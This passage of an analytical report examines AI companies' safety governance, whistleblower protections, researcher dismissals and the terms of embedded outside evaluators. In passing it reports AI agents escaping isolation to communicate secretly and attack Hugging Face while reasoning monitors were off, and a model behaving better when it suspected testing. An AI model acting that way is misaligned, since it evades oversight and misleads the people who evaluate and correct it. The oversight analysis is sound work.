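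Nobody can count the failures that researchers never wrote up. In February 2025 *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* noted that few negative results about the method had appeared, although many groups had been working on it. Some of those groups had probably tried it on a practical task, found that it did worse than other methods, and moved on. University researchers and nonprofits leave failures unpublished, as companies do, because a failed experiment is hard to publish and dull to write about.

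The negative results also depend on fewer people than the table suggests. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's team, co-wrote its report and the MIT study, and Wu's team thanked him for advice. Academics have an incentive to publish negative results, because refuting a popular method attracts attention. The Danish rebuttal suggests that the first assessment of steering was somewhat too harsh.

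Medical researchers register trials before they begin, so that others can see which ones never reported a result. Interpretability researchers have no such custom, so when a seller announces that its probe caught a deceptive model, readers can't tell whether the seller ran one test or 30. A public register of planned blind audits would be cheap. It would only need to list the tool, the number of models and the measure of success before anyone saw the answers. Outsiders could then ask about any audit that had no result after a year.

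## How AI companies organise their own safety staff and treat dissent

Anthropic and Google DeepMind had little to lose by being frank about interpretability tools they gave away. But their researchers also study the models their employers sell, and unfavourable findings about one of those models could delay a lucrative release. How freely staff report such findings depends on who has the power to act on them and on how the company treats those who report them.

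### Who can delay a release

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to how dangerous its models could be. The policy had reached version 3.3 by May 2026, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2023). Two co-founders have held the most relevant posts. Chris Olah has led interpretability research. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, and under the policy at the time, he and the chief executive decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. A company can't easily ignore or dismiss its co-founders, but they own a lot of its shares, and Kaplan was judging models he had helped produce.

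Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in the company and can appoint a majority of its directors. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, version 3.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy requires both the board and the trust to approve a release if the case for it rests partly on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what already exists. Anthropic might argue, for example, that its model helps a would-be weapon maker no more than rival models do.

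Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, and the company needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. This makes it harder for managers to pick a lenient reviewer. American companies have a similar safeguard, in which directors rather than managers choose the auditor. But the trust doesn't appear to have a general veto over releases.

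OpenAI's overseers have more formal power. When OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, its nonprofit parent kept a Safety and Security Committee that can halt the release of a model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of that change, cites court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter. He said the committee had formally requested delays twice, caused other delays by asking for more data, and met no pushback. This is probably the best public evidence that a body overseeing an AI company uses such a power. OpenAI hasn't explained when or why the committee stepped in, so outsiders can't tell whether an interpretability finding played a part.

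The committee's members work part-time, and the campaign found no public sign that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help them check the company. Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not sit on the company's board. OpenAI's agreements with two state attorneys general required a second such director within a year of the restructuring, but OpenAI had not named one by September 2026. It had appointed two new directors to both boards, and both run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers.

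OpenAI has two sets of safety rules, and the stricter one is harder to enforce. Under its Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California and EU rules. According to Not For Private Gain, it omits the advisory group's role, makes outside input optional and barely covers models that OpenAI uses only internally. California can fine OpenAI for breaking the second framework, so the company has a stronger legal reason to follow it than to follow the Preparedness Framework.

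The teams under these bodies keep changing. In 2024 OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this to The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026) and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Both accounts could describe the same arrangement. A single head of safety gives researchers a clear way to raise concerns with management, but specialists spread across other teams may find it harder to object together.

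Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. In 2025 it described a Responsibility and Safety Council and an AGI Safety Council, which its co-founder Shane Legg leads. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, these councils or a Google compliance council would approve the company's response if a model neared a dangerous capability. Its interpretability researchers work in the part of the company that studies AGI safety. Google DeepMind has no counterpart to Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's nonprofit, so a disagreement that its leaders can't settle goes to Google and its parent, Alphabet. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had turned down DeepMind's long-standing request for more legal independence.

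### Warnings that stopped below the top

A committee can use its veto only if it hears about a problem in time. Before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, several people at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem. According to Not For Private Gain, a team noticed in May that AI agents that were supposed to be isolated were talking to one another on an improvised message board, but didn't understand what it meant. On June 27 OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a test of the agents' hacking ability, and advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

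Two employees had also warned executives, months before the attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) covers a letter in which 20 House Democrats cited this account from The New York Times. The lawmakers added that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter in August.

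OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning did not run on these tests. In October it said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. The replay somewhat overstates the monitors' ability, since OpenAI built them after learning what went wrong. Still, it suggests that the company's failure to monitor was due more to a lack of will than a lack of means. A better interpretability tool would not have helped if managers had left it switched off for the same reason.

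Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about the message board or the employees' warnings. If nobody did, OpenAI had the same problem as Guidant, where many people saw the fault reports but it was unclear who should act on them.

### An adverse finding in a system card

When an AI developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a long report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, includes a case that shows fairly clearly what in-house interpretability can add. The model had behaved better than its predecessors in tests for misalignment, but in about 13% of the conversations in one set of automated tests, it remarked that it might be in a test. If a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will behave with real users.

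Anthropic's interpretability researchers compared Sonnet 4.5's internal activity at different stages of training and found that features related to fake or suspicious content became more active in the test scenarios as training went on. When they used steering to suppress this apparent awareness of being tested, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Anthropic concluded that suspicion explained part of the improvement in the model's behaviour, but that the model still compared well with earlier ones. It released Sonnet 4.5 and published the finding in the system card.

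Publishing this finding counts in Anthropic's favour, because it made the company's safety scores less impressive and outsiders could not have discovered it without access to the model's internals. But the finding was only mildly adverse and came with a reassuring conclusion. Anthropic itself had run the test, interpreted the result and decided that the remaining risk was acceptable. Steering can also disturb more than the property it targets, so the size of the change is uncertain.

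In this case, interpretability findings informed the release decision but did not block the release. No AI company appears to have reported stopping a release solely because of an interpretability finding. OpenAI paused some of its work on the Astra model in August 2026 because of the model's hacking ability and the Hugging Face attack, which people could see without looking inside the model.

These decisions also involve a lot of judgement. Murrie's forensic experts had a much weaker tie to their side than employees have to their company, and it still influenced their scores. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In response, it wrote a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, and published a version of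 it. Anthropic has also disclosed breaches of its own policy, including evaluations that it finished three days late and some that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Those lapses were small, so they are weak evidence of how it would handle a large one.

### Promises not to criticise

For years OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Willison (2024), reported that the promise lasted for life and that even admitting it existed was a violation. Employees who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), often worth millions of dollars.

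A forum post from that year, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed non-disparagement agreements. At the time, only five had publicly confirmed that OpenAI had released them. The list included people who had gone on to work at AI evaluators and government safety institutes, and readers of their evaluations could not have known about any such agreement. The estimate is closer to an upper bound than a count, because some of the people first listed replied that they had never signed, and one former employee argued that the post's interpretation of part of the agreement was too broad.

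After Piper's report, OpenAI dropped the terms and wrote to former staff. Altman said he hadn't known about the threat to their shares, though his signature was on company documents that gave OpenAI broad power over those shares. OpenAI released some people from the promise but told others only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker because a company can change its intentions. One former employee who was released thought the secrecy clause still barred them from mentioning it, and had to ask permission.

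Cancelling these agreements probably removed only a small part of the pressure. A former OpenAI employee who worked at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote under the post that the risk of losing money had never affected any decision. They had sold all their OpenAI shares to avoid a conflict of interest. They thought confidentiality agreements and a company's informal powers, such as losing interest in a joint research project or making life harder for a critic's colleagues, did more to prevent criticism.

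Anthropic had used such terms too, though less aggressively. A co-founder wrote in 2024 that the company had included them by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested shares. Anthropic had begun removing them that June. It said that anyone who had signed could say so, and that it would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns. Readers asked why the waiver didn't cover other criticism. Their question was reasonable because safety concerns are often hard to separate from complaints about management, as when an engineer says that her boss rushed a test.

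The critic who objected to Goodfire's non-disparagement agreements also alleged that some were secret, and McGrath did not dispute this in his reply. The allegation comes from one person, and there is no public record of how many people signed or whether Goodfire has released them from the agreements.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. OpenAI told CBS News that the three had broken its rules on handling information and that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

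Each of the three reported a different explanation for being fired. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Balesni said the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said she had received access to the inbox for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove her access, but it hadn't done so.

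In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied that they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They wrote that the investigation had no precedent, so managers were still inventing the rules while Korbak tried to follow them. They said Balesni had been arranging commitments between companies to keep models' reasoning readable, with the knowledge of board members and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang, they said, had told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening the email. They also denied leaking a story about the Astra model to the press.

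OpenAI maintained that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), it said that the three had broken its rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An internal memo read, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." In its public statement, covered in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI cited a breach of trust but gave no specifics. METR declined to comment.

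OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, the safety organisation that worked with METR on the investigation. Constantin repeats this report. Deleted messages would explain why OpenAI lost trust, because the company could no longer check what its staff had shared. But many people use the setting for privacy, and using it doesn't show that the messages contained secrets. OpenAI could have a legitimate case that it can't make in public without disclosing more confidential material, but it could at least give the three researchers a written explanation.

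Koch and two co-authors (2026) drew a harsher conclusion in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. Altman had called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators access like that of employees, and OpenAI had signed a White House accord that included a commitment to outside auditing. OpenAI dismissed the three researchers two days after the accord. Koch and the co-authors help AI whistleblowers, so they are hardly neutral, and the timing doesn't reveal OpenAI's motive. The dismissed researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to retreat from outside assessment, but it named four assessors in November, so it did not abandon the idea.

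They also warned that colleagues would become afraid to speak. This could be true even if OpenAI had good grounds for dismissing them. Staff knew only that three people who often talked to outside safety groups had lost their jobs. Without knowing exactly which rule, if any, the three had broken, the safest response was to talk to such groups less. The evidence for this chilling effect comes mostly from the three themselves, who have an obvious interest in the matter. An anonymous staff survey like Boeing's, repeated each year, would be more informative.

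OpenAI had been through similar disputes before. In 2024 it dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). Another researcher left after accusing the company of silencing research (eWeek, *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*). OpenAI denied the accusation and said it had expanded its economic research. The cases differ too much to prove a policy, but a cautious employee would probably notice them.

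### What the law protects

The most directly relevant American law is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers of the most advanced models may not punish these employees for reporting serious dangers, or make them sign contracts that prevent such reports. To be protected, employees need reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

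The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, update the person who reported every month, and share reports with directors and officers every quarter. In court, the employee has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons.

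Suppose an interpretability researcher finds that a deception probe stopped working during training, and her managers release the model anyway. The faulty probe may not be a catastrophic danger. But if the company has told the public that it relies on the probe to control such dangers, that statement could be materially misleading, which SB 53 forbids. She could then report the problem to her managers or the state's attorney general with legal protection.

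SB 53 would not protect an employee for telling METR or a journalist. It covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Even if OpenAI dismissed Korbak for talking to METR, he might have no claim under SB 53 unless he could show that the company was also punishing him for a protected report. In their letter, the House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, a promise that would matter less if the law already protected them fully.

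SB 53 is even less help to employees of companies that sell interpretability tools. It applies to developers that train models with an enormous amount of computing power, and Goodfire almost certainly isn't one. A Goodfire employee who discovered that a monitor missed half of a model's lies would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking to the government or to a superior. That law might not protect her, because selling a product that works poorly is often legal. If she found a danger in a customer's model, SB 53 would protect the customer's safety staff but not her.

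The EU's whistleblower directive goes further in some respects. It covers contractors and suppliers' staff as well as employees, and protects some disclosures to the public when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. It was due to cover breaches of the EU's AI Act from August 2026. But it would help only with conduct that breaches EU law, and most of the leading developers' safety staff work in the United States.

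### What in-house teams can do

The best argument for in-house teams is that some tests are almost impossible without them. The researchers who studied Sonnet 4.5 could compare versions from different stages of training and repeat the test before release. An outside assessor with a few weeks of access might have received only the final version. Employees also know which shortcuts their colleagues took and can fix a fault the same day instead of writing a report about it.

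Safety staff inside a company can also have influence. Balesni was discussing limits on unreadable models with executives and board members, which few outsiders could do. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition about pacing the development of frontier AI. Wang had coined the term "pacing", but no public evidence links her dismissal to the petition. A company would find it hard to punish hundreds of employees at once, but much easier to punish one researcher who reports a specific fault. Bad news from interpretability research will usually come first from one or two people, because few others understand the evidence.

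Employees who own shares in their company have a conflict of interest, but the risk of losing their jobs may matter more. Suppose a researcher has been granted $3 million in shares and has earned half of them so far. If publishing an adverse finding reduces the company's value by 2%, she loses $60,000. If the company dismisses her for publishing it, she loses her salary and the unearned shares, worth $1.5 million. Even without the salary, that is 25 times her loss from the lower share price. Letting safety staff sell their shares would therefore do much less for their independence than protecting them from dismissal, for example by requiring a board committee to approve it.

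A firm that sells tools to several companies spreads this risk, but its employees still depend on one employer. A product researcher at Goodfire and an in-house researcher at Anthropic are in much the same position if they find something that would embarrass their employer.

The METR employee who commented on OpenAI's exit agreements passed on a colleague's suggestion that could let staff dissent without resigning. A company would publicly mark its most important safety commitments, and employees could anonymously add corrections that would appear beside them. If a system card claimed that a probe had found no deception, the person who ran the probe could add that it had never worked on that version of the model. The company would need to confirm that the author was an employee without learning which one, which is difficult when a team is small.

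## Terms under which outside assessors work inside AI companies

In-house researchers can examine a model more closely than anyone else, but their careers depend on its developer. Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work inside an AI company, where they can see non-public models and records. They are meant to have access similar to that of in-house researchers without depending on the developer for their careers. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to bring in some embedded assessors, after details emerged of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

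Assessors embedded in AI companies need the company's permission to be there, and they have to negotiate with it over what they can see, whom they can talk to and what they can publish. People often compare them to the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, who, unlike the assessors, have a legal right to be there.

### Five agreements

The terms have improved a lot in a year. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from contracts that required outside testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. The contracts treated an unreleased model's outputs as confidential, so a tester who found a serious fault in one could publish it only if OpenAI agreed.

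METR had more freedom in early 2026, when it studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies had no right to approve the public report. But each company could withdraw before approving the use of its non-public information, and readers would never have learned that it had taken part.

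The table compares the agreements announced that autumn. "Unclear" means that public descriptions of an agreement leave the point open.

| Agreement | Legal form | Products sold | Payment | Scope | Main audience | Publication and redaction | Access to employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Nonprofit | None known | None, but free tokens | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Public | No veto; Anthropic can redact non-public information, and METR can report the effect | About 15 interviews |
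| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Public benefit corporation | Watcher | Unclear | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Public, through two reports | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must join the loop for others |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Public benefit corporation | Silico | Unclear | Monitoring and debugging training runs, and alignment | OpenAI's researchers | Will publish some findings; OpenAI can redact confidential material | Unclear |
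| METR at OpenAI | Nonprofit | None known | Unclear | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitors is planned | Unclear | Can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential material | Unclear |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Nonprofit | Docent | None, but OpenAI covers computing | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | OpenAI and the public | Editorial control, but no results on internal-only models; OpenAI can ask for redactions | Unclear |

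METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to what the companies promised. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the access as employee-like, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied equipment and a workspace.

OpenAI's agreements are narrower. Altman had also promised employee-like access, but Transluce says it has much less than that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Such access matters because employees often know about faults that are never formally documented. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded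 assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who haven't been pre-approved.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued in September that outsiders needed the same access as an employee, because the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose long before anyone would have tested a finished model. Seven weeks later, Apollo accepted a pilot with limited access. Accepting was probably sensible, since refusing would have left it with even less, but the compromise shows how little bargaining power an assessor has when a company can choose another.

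### What assessors can publish

A right to publish does little for outside assessors if the company can remove the evidence. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best test of this so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks from August 12. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

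METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the material could help rival developers move faster, which is plausible for data about how a company speeds up its research. A safety organisation might want the same redactions. But readers can't check METR's reasoning and have to trust its judgement, so METR's own independence matters more.

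METR was at least able to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers who see that a conclusion rests on hidden evidence can give it less weight, which they would have no reason to do if the report had been edited without notice.

METR's access to private documents also let it check Anthropic's public claims. In August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a great deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's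 public statement was not false, but only people with access to the private version could have known that the statement sounded more confident than the analysis behind it.

OpenAI's rules for Apollo include an unusual restriction on publishing what employees tell its assessors. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the monitor's logs. Otherwise it needs formal confirmation from OpenAI. According to Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can decline, but Apollo can then disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, and Apollo's right to report a refusal makes the rule harder to abuse. The engineer gets less protection, because asking OpenAI to confirm the story may reveal who told it.

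Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish anything about such models, even if it finds that one deceived the company's researchers. However, its unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, which can halt a release. This is a safeguard because the findings can reach the committee without passing through managers who might want to soften them. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. OpenAI still approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant any extra access they request.

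### Goodfire's two roles at OpenAI

Goodfire's agreement is the hardest to call an independent assessment. Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI and use its own platform to examine the models. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, the findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. Goodfire will also publish findings as the work goes on. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, though he was glad OpenAI was getting the help.

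His description seems fair, and contract work of this kind could be very useful. Someone who finds a fault in a training run does the most good by telling the people who can change the run that day. OpenAI says it makes its researchers the main audience in order to improve safety, and Goodfire has its own reason to want that audience. McGrath had argued that a method that really makes models safer is worthless unless frontier companies use it. An engineer fixing a model may well get more help from a paid supplier with good tools than from an independent critic with bad ones.

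OpenAI presents Goodfire alongside METR, Apollo and Transluce as one of its embedded assessors, so the public may treat Goodfire's work as certification even though Goodfire mainly supplies a debugging tool. If a probe on Goodfire's platform finds no deception during a training run, neither company has much reason to check whether the probe missed any.

In September 2026 more than 100 people signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations. Under the letter's conditions, an embedded evaluator should not be owned or governed by a frontier AI company, have "other significant commercial business" with the company it works in, or accept payment that depends on its findings.

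Whether Goodfire meets the commercial condition depends on facts that aren't public. Goodfire fails if OpenAI also makes a large purchase of Silico for its ordinary research. If OpenAI uses the platform only for the assessment, someone could argue that this isn't "other" business. But that reading would let a company escape the condition by calling everything it sells part of the assessment, so it can't be what the signatories intended. The wording also doesn't mention a possible acquisition. After the reported sale talks, the hope of a new offer from OpenAI could influence Goodfire much more than any likely fee.

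Anthropic's stake in Goodfire creates the opposite pressure, since Anthropic might benefit from bad news about OpenAI, its main rival. The two conflicts don't cancel out, because Goodfire could be lenient about faults that would delay an OpenAI release and harsh about faults that only make OpenAI look worse than Anthropic. Goodfire has shown no sign of doing either.

OpenAI could make Goodfire's results more credible without removing it from the programme. It could publish what it pays Goodfire, if anything, and whether any sale talks are continuing. It could also ask METR, which is already assessing OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, to look for the same faults in that run with different methods. A disagreement would be a reason to investigate further, though it would not show who was right.

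Accenture, like Goodfire, is an awkward case. Anthropic is using the large consulting firm as an evaluator, although the two companies announced a multi-year partnership in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude. Anthropic requires that its evaluators hold no equity in it and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture probably meets those requirements because it is so big. It is less likely to pass the letter's test, under which business can be significant even if neither company depends on it.

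The letter is not binding, and several signatories' organisations have since accepted less than it calls for. Transluce's chief executive and chief scientist signed a call for access equal to that of highly privileged employees. To its credit, Transluce describes its own access plainly, but its agreement suggests that companies can still set terms well below what evaluators consider the minimum.

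### AEF-1 and its gaps

AEF-1, which the forum published in December 2025, is the closest evaluators have to a common standard. It includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results. Under AEF-1, the company that provides the model must not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy and clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. More specific questions cover shareholdings and whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the model's developer or a direct competitor.

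AEF-1 prohibits control but mostly handles other conflicts of interest through disclosure. It can't guarantee that an evaluator is unbiased. Experiments on advisers with conflicts of interest also suggest that readers won't know how much to discount an evaluator's findings because of a disclosed interest. AEF-1 is still useful because evaluators who answer the same questions are easier to compare.

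The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman has published the most detailed criticism. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) argued that money and staff move too freely between AI companies, charities and the evaluators in the forum. People involved with the forum contacted him and pointed him to the AEF-1 standard. He responded with a second essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), which describes the standard as full of loopholes.

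His strongest criticism is that the checklist asks whether evaluators "simultaneously work" for the developer or a competitor, so someone who left the company last month or is about to join it can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman found that METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had an author who had recently left OpenAI, one of the companies the report covered, and that its AEF-1 checklist did not include this former job.

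Bak-Coleman also pointed out that one evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The answer to AEF-1's question about simultaneous employment was still no, but METR disclosed the talks in the same section of its report, which is how he knew about them. AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts covers job talks, even though the specific question does not. The standard's principle is therefore sound, but a less scrupulous evaluator could answer the specific questions truthfully and leave such talks out.

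Disclosing the talks doesn't remove the problem. A hint of future work helped sway Murrie's forensic experts, and a job at Anthropic could be worth far more. Readers also can't tell which parts of the assessment this evaluator influenced. The test in METR's own policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less. That is a better test than whether somebody is on two payrolls, though METR applies it to itself. OpenAI's announcement of its embedded assessments includes a section on conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. A waiting period before an assessor can join the company would help reduce the influence of a possible job, as it does for senior bank examiners.

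Bak-Coleman's criticism of competitors' stakes is partly right. AEF-1 bars a company from controlling the evaluator that tests its model but doesn't expressly bar a rival from doing so, so in principle Anthropic could own an evaluator that assessed OpenAI. The evaluator would have to disclose the stake, as Goodfire would if it reported under AEF-1 and Anthropic still held its shares. Bak-Coleman acknowledges this, and that the public record doesn't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a stricter rule for the panels that write their guidelines. A panellist with ties to the maker of a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. Goodfire could follow a similar rule by supplying measurements of OpenAI's models and letting an assessor without such ties write the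 conclusions.

His point about future access may be the most important, because an assessor that annoys a company may not be invited back, and no disclosure form can fix that. METR has been unusually candid about this, writing that its need for good relationships influenced the design of its early 2026 study, including the silent exit, and how hard it pushed back on redactions. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out such claims is reasonable, but it biases the report if flattering claims don't have to meet the same standard. METR stood by its conclusions and called for clearer disclosure rules in future assessments.

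The same pressure exists in the newer agreements. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but haven't settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while it still has to negotiate access for its second. The open letter calls for protection against retaliation. That protection would cover a lawsuit or a funding cut, but retaliation would be much harder to prove if the company chose a different assessor next time.

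Finally, Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. These stakes can matter, because a donor with a large stake in Anthropic could lose money after an adverse finding and have less to give. But to disclose them, the evaluator would have to know what each donor owns, and tracing every investment behind a charitable foundation could take more work than some evaluations. A rule limited to the largest donors would cover most of the money with much less effort.

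### Donations and careers

Transluce has partly separated its funding from AI developers. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 6% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce received nothing directly from AI developers and, as of November 2026, had carried out no paid evaluations, though its policy allows them.

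More than a third of Transluce's revenue came from people who worked at two of the companies it might assess. These donations differ from a fee because Anthropic can't order its employees to stop giving, and some of them may give because they want someone to scrutinise their employer. But many own shares in Anthropic, so their ability to give probably rises and falls with its value. The imbalance in donations between the two companies' employees could also look bad if Transluce criticised OpenAI more severely than Anthropic, even if OpenAI deserved it.

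Few organisations publish figures like these, but Transluce counts only donors who were employees when they gave. Its figures would leave out an early investor with a billion dollars in Anthropic shares, a foundation funded by such an investor, and an engineer who resigned in January and donated in February. Bak-Coleman's first essay is about these indirect ties.

He compares the evaluators to an environmental group called "Cleaner Futures", funded by a charity that depends on oil money. He expects people to reply that donors have moved their shares into charities or that former employees have sold theirs, and answers that the public has to trust the structure, not just the individuals. The comparison is effective, but a person's connections to a company don't show whether they favour it, and former employees can be its best-informed critics. One of his examples, Page Hedley, once advised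 OpenAI on policy and now leads the evaluator Guidelight, but also helped organise Not For Private Gain, the campaign against OpenAI's restructuring.

A ban on former employees would also exclude many of the few people who can interpret a frontier developer's internal data. A narrower rule would make more sense. Transluce already bars people from evaluating a developer if they work for it, or if they or a close relative have a significant financial interest in it. It could extend this rule to people who left the developer within the past two years or are discussing a job there, while still letting them explain technical details to the team.

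### Pooled money, assurance levels and the law

The most popular remedy for the conflict of interest that arises when developers pay their own assessors is a pooled assessment fund. Developers would pay into it, perhaps in proportion to the computing power they use for training, and an independent board would choose and pay the assessors. An assessor that earns a third of its income from each of three developers can now lose a third of its income by writing a harsh report. It wouldn't face that risk if the same money came from a pool and the developers couldn't choose the assessor.

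The letter's call for funding that continues after an unflattering report suggests this kind of arrangement. Part of it already exists. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with some philanthropists, set up an AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million, but it makes research grants and doesn't assign assessors to companies.

A pooled fund would help Goodfire more than it would help METR or Transluce. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI for its pilot. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it offered compensation to all its outside assessors, that some declined it, and that payment never depended on results. Assessors that decline payment still need the companies to let them in, which is the harder problem to solve. Central payment was only one part of the reform in Gujarat, too. A pooled fund would also need the power to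 send assessors into a company that didn't want them, and developers are unlikely to grant that power voluntarily.

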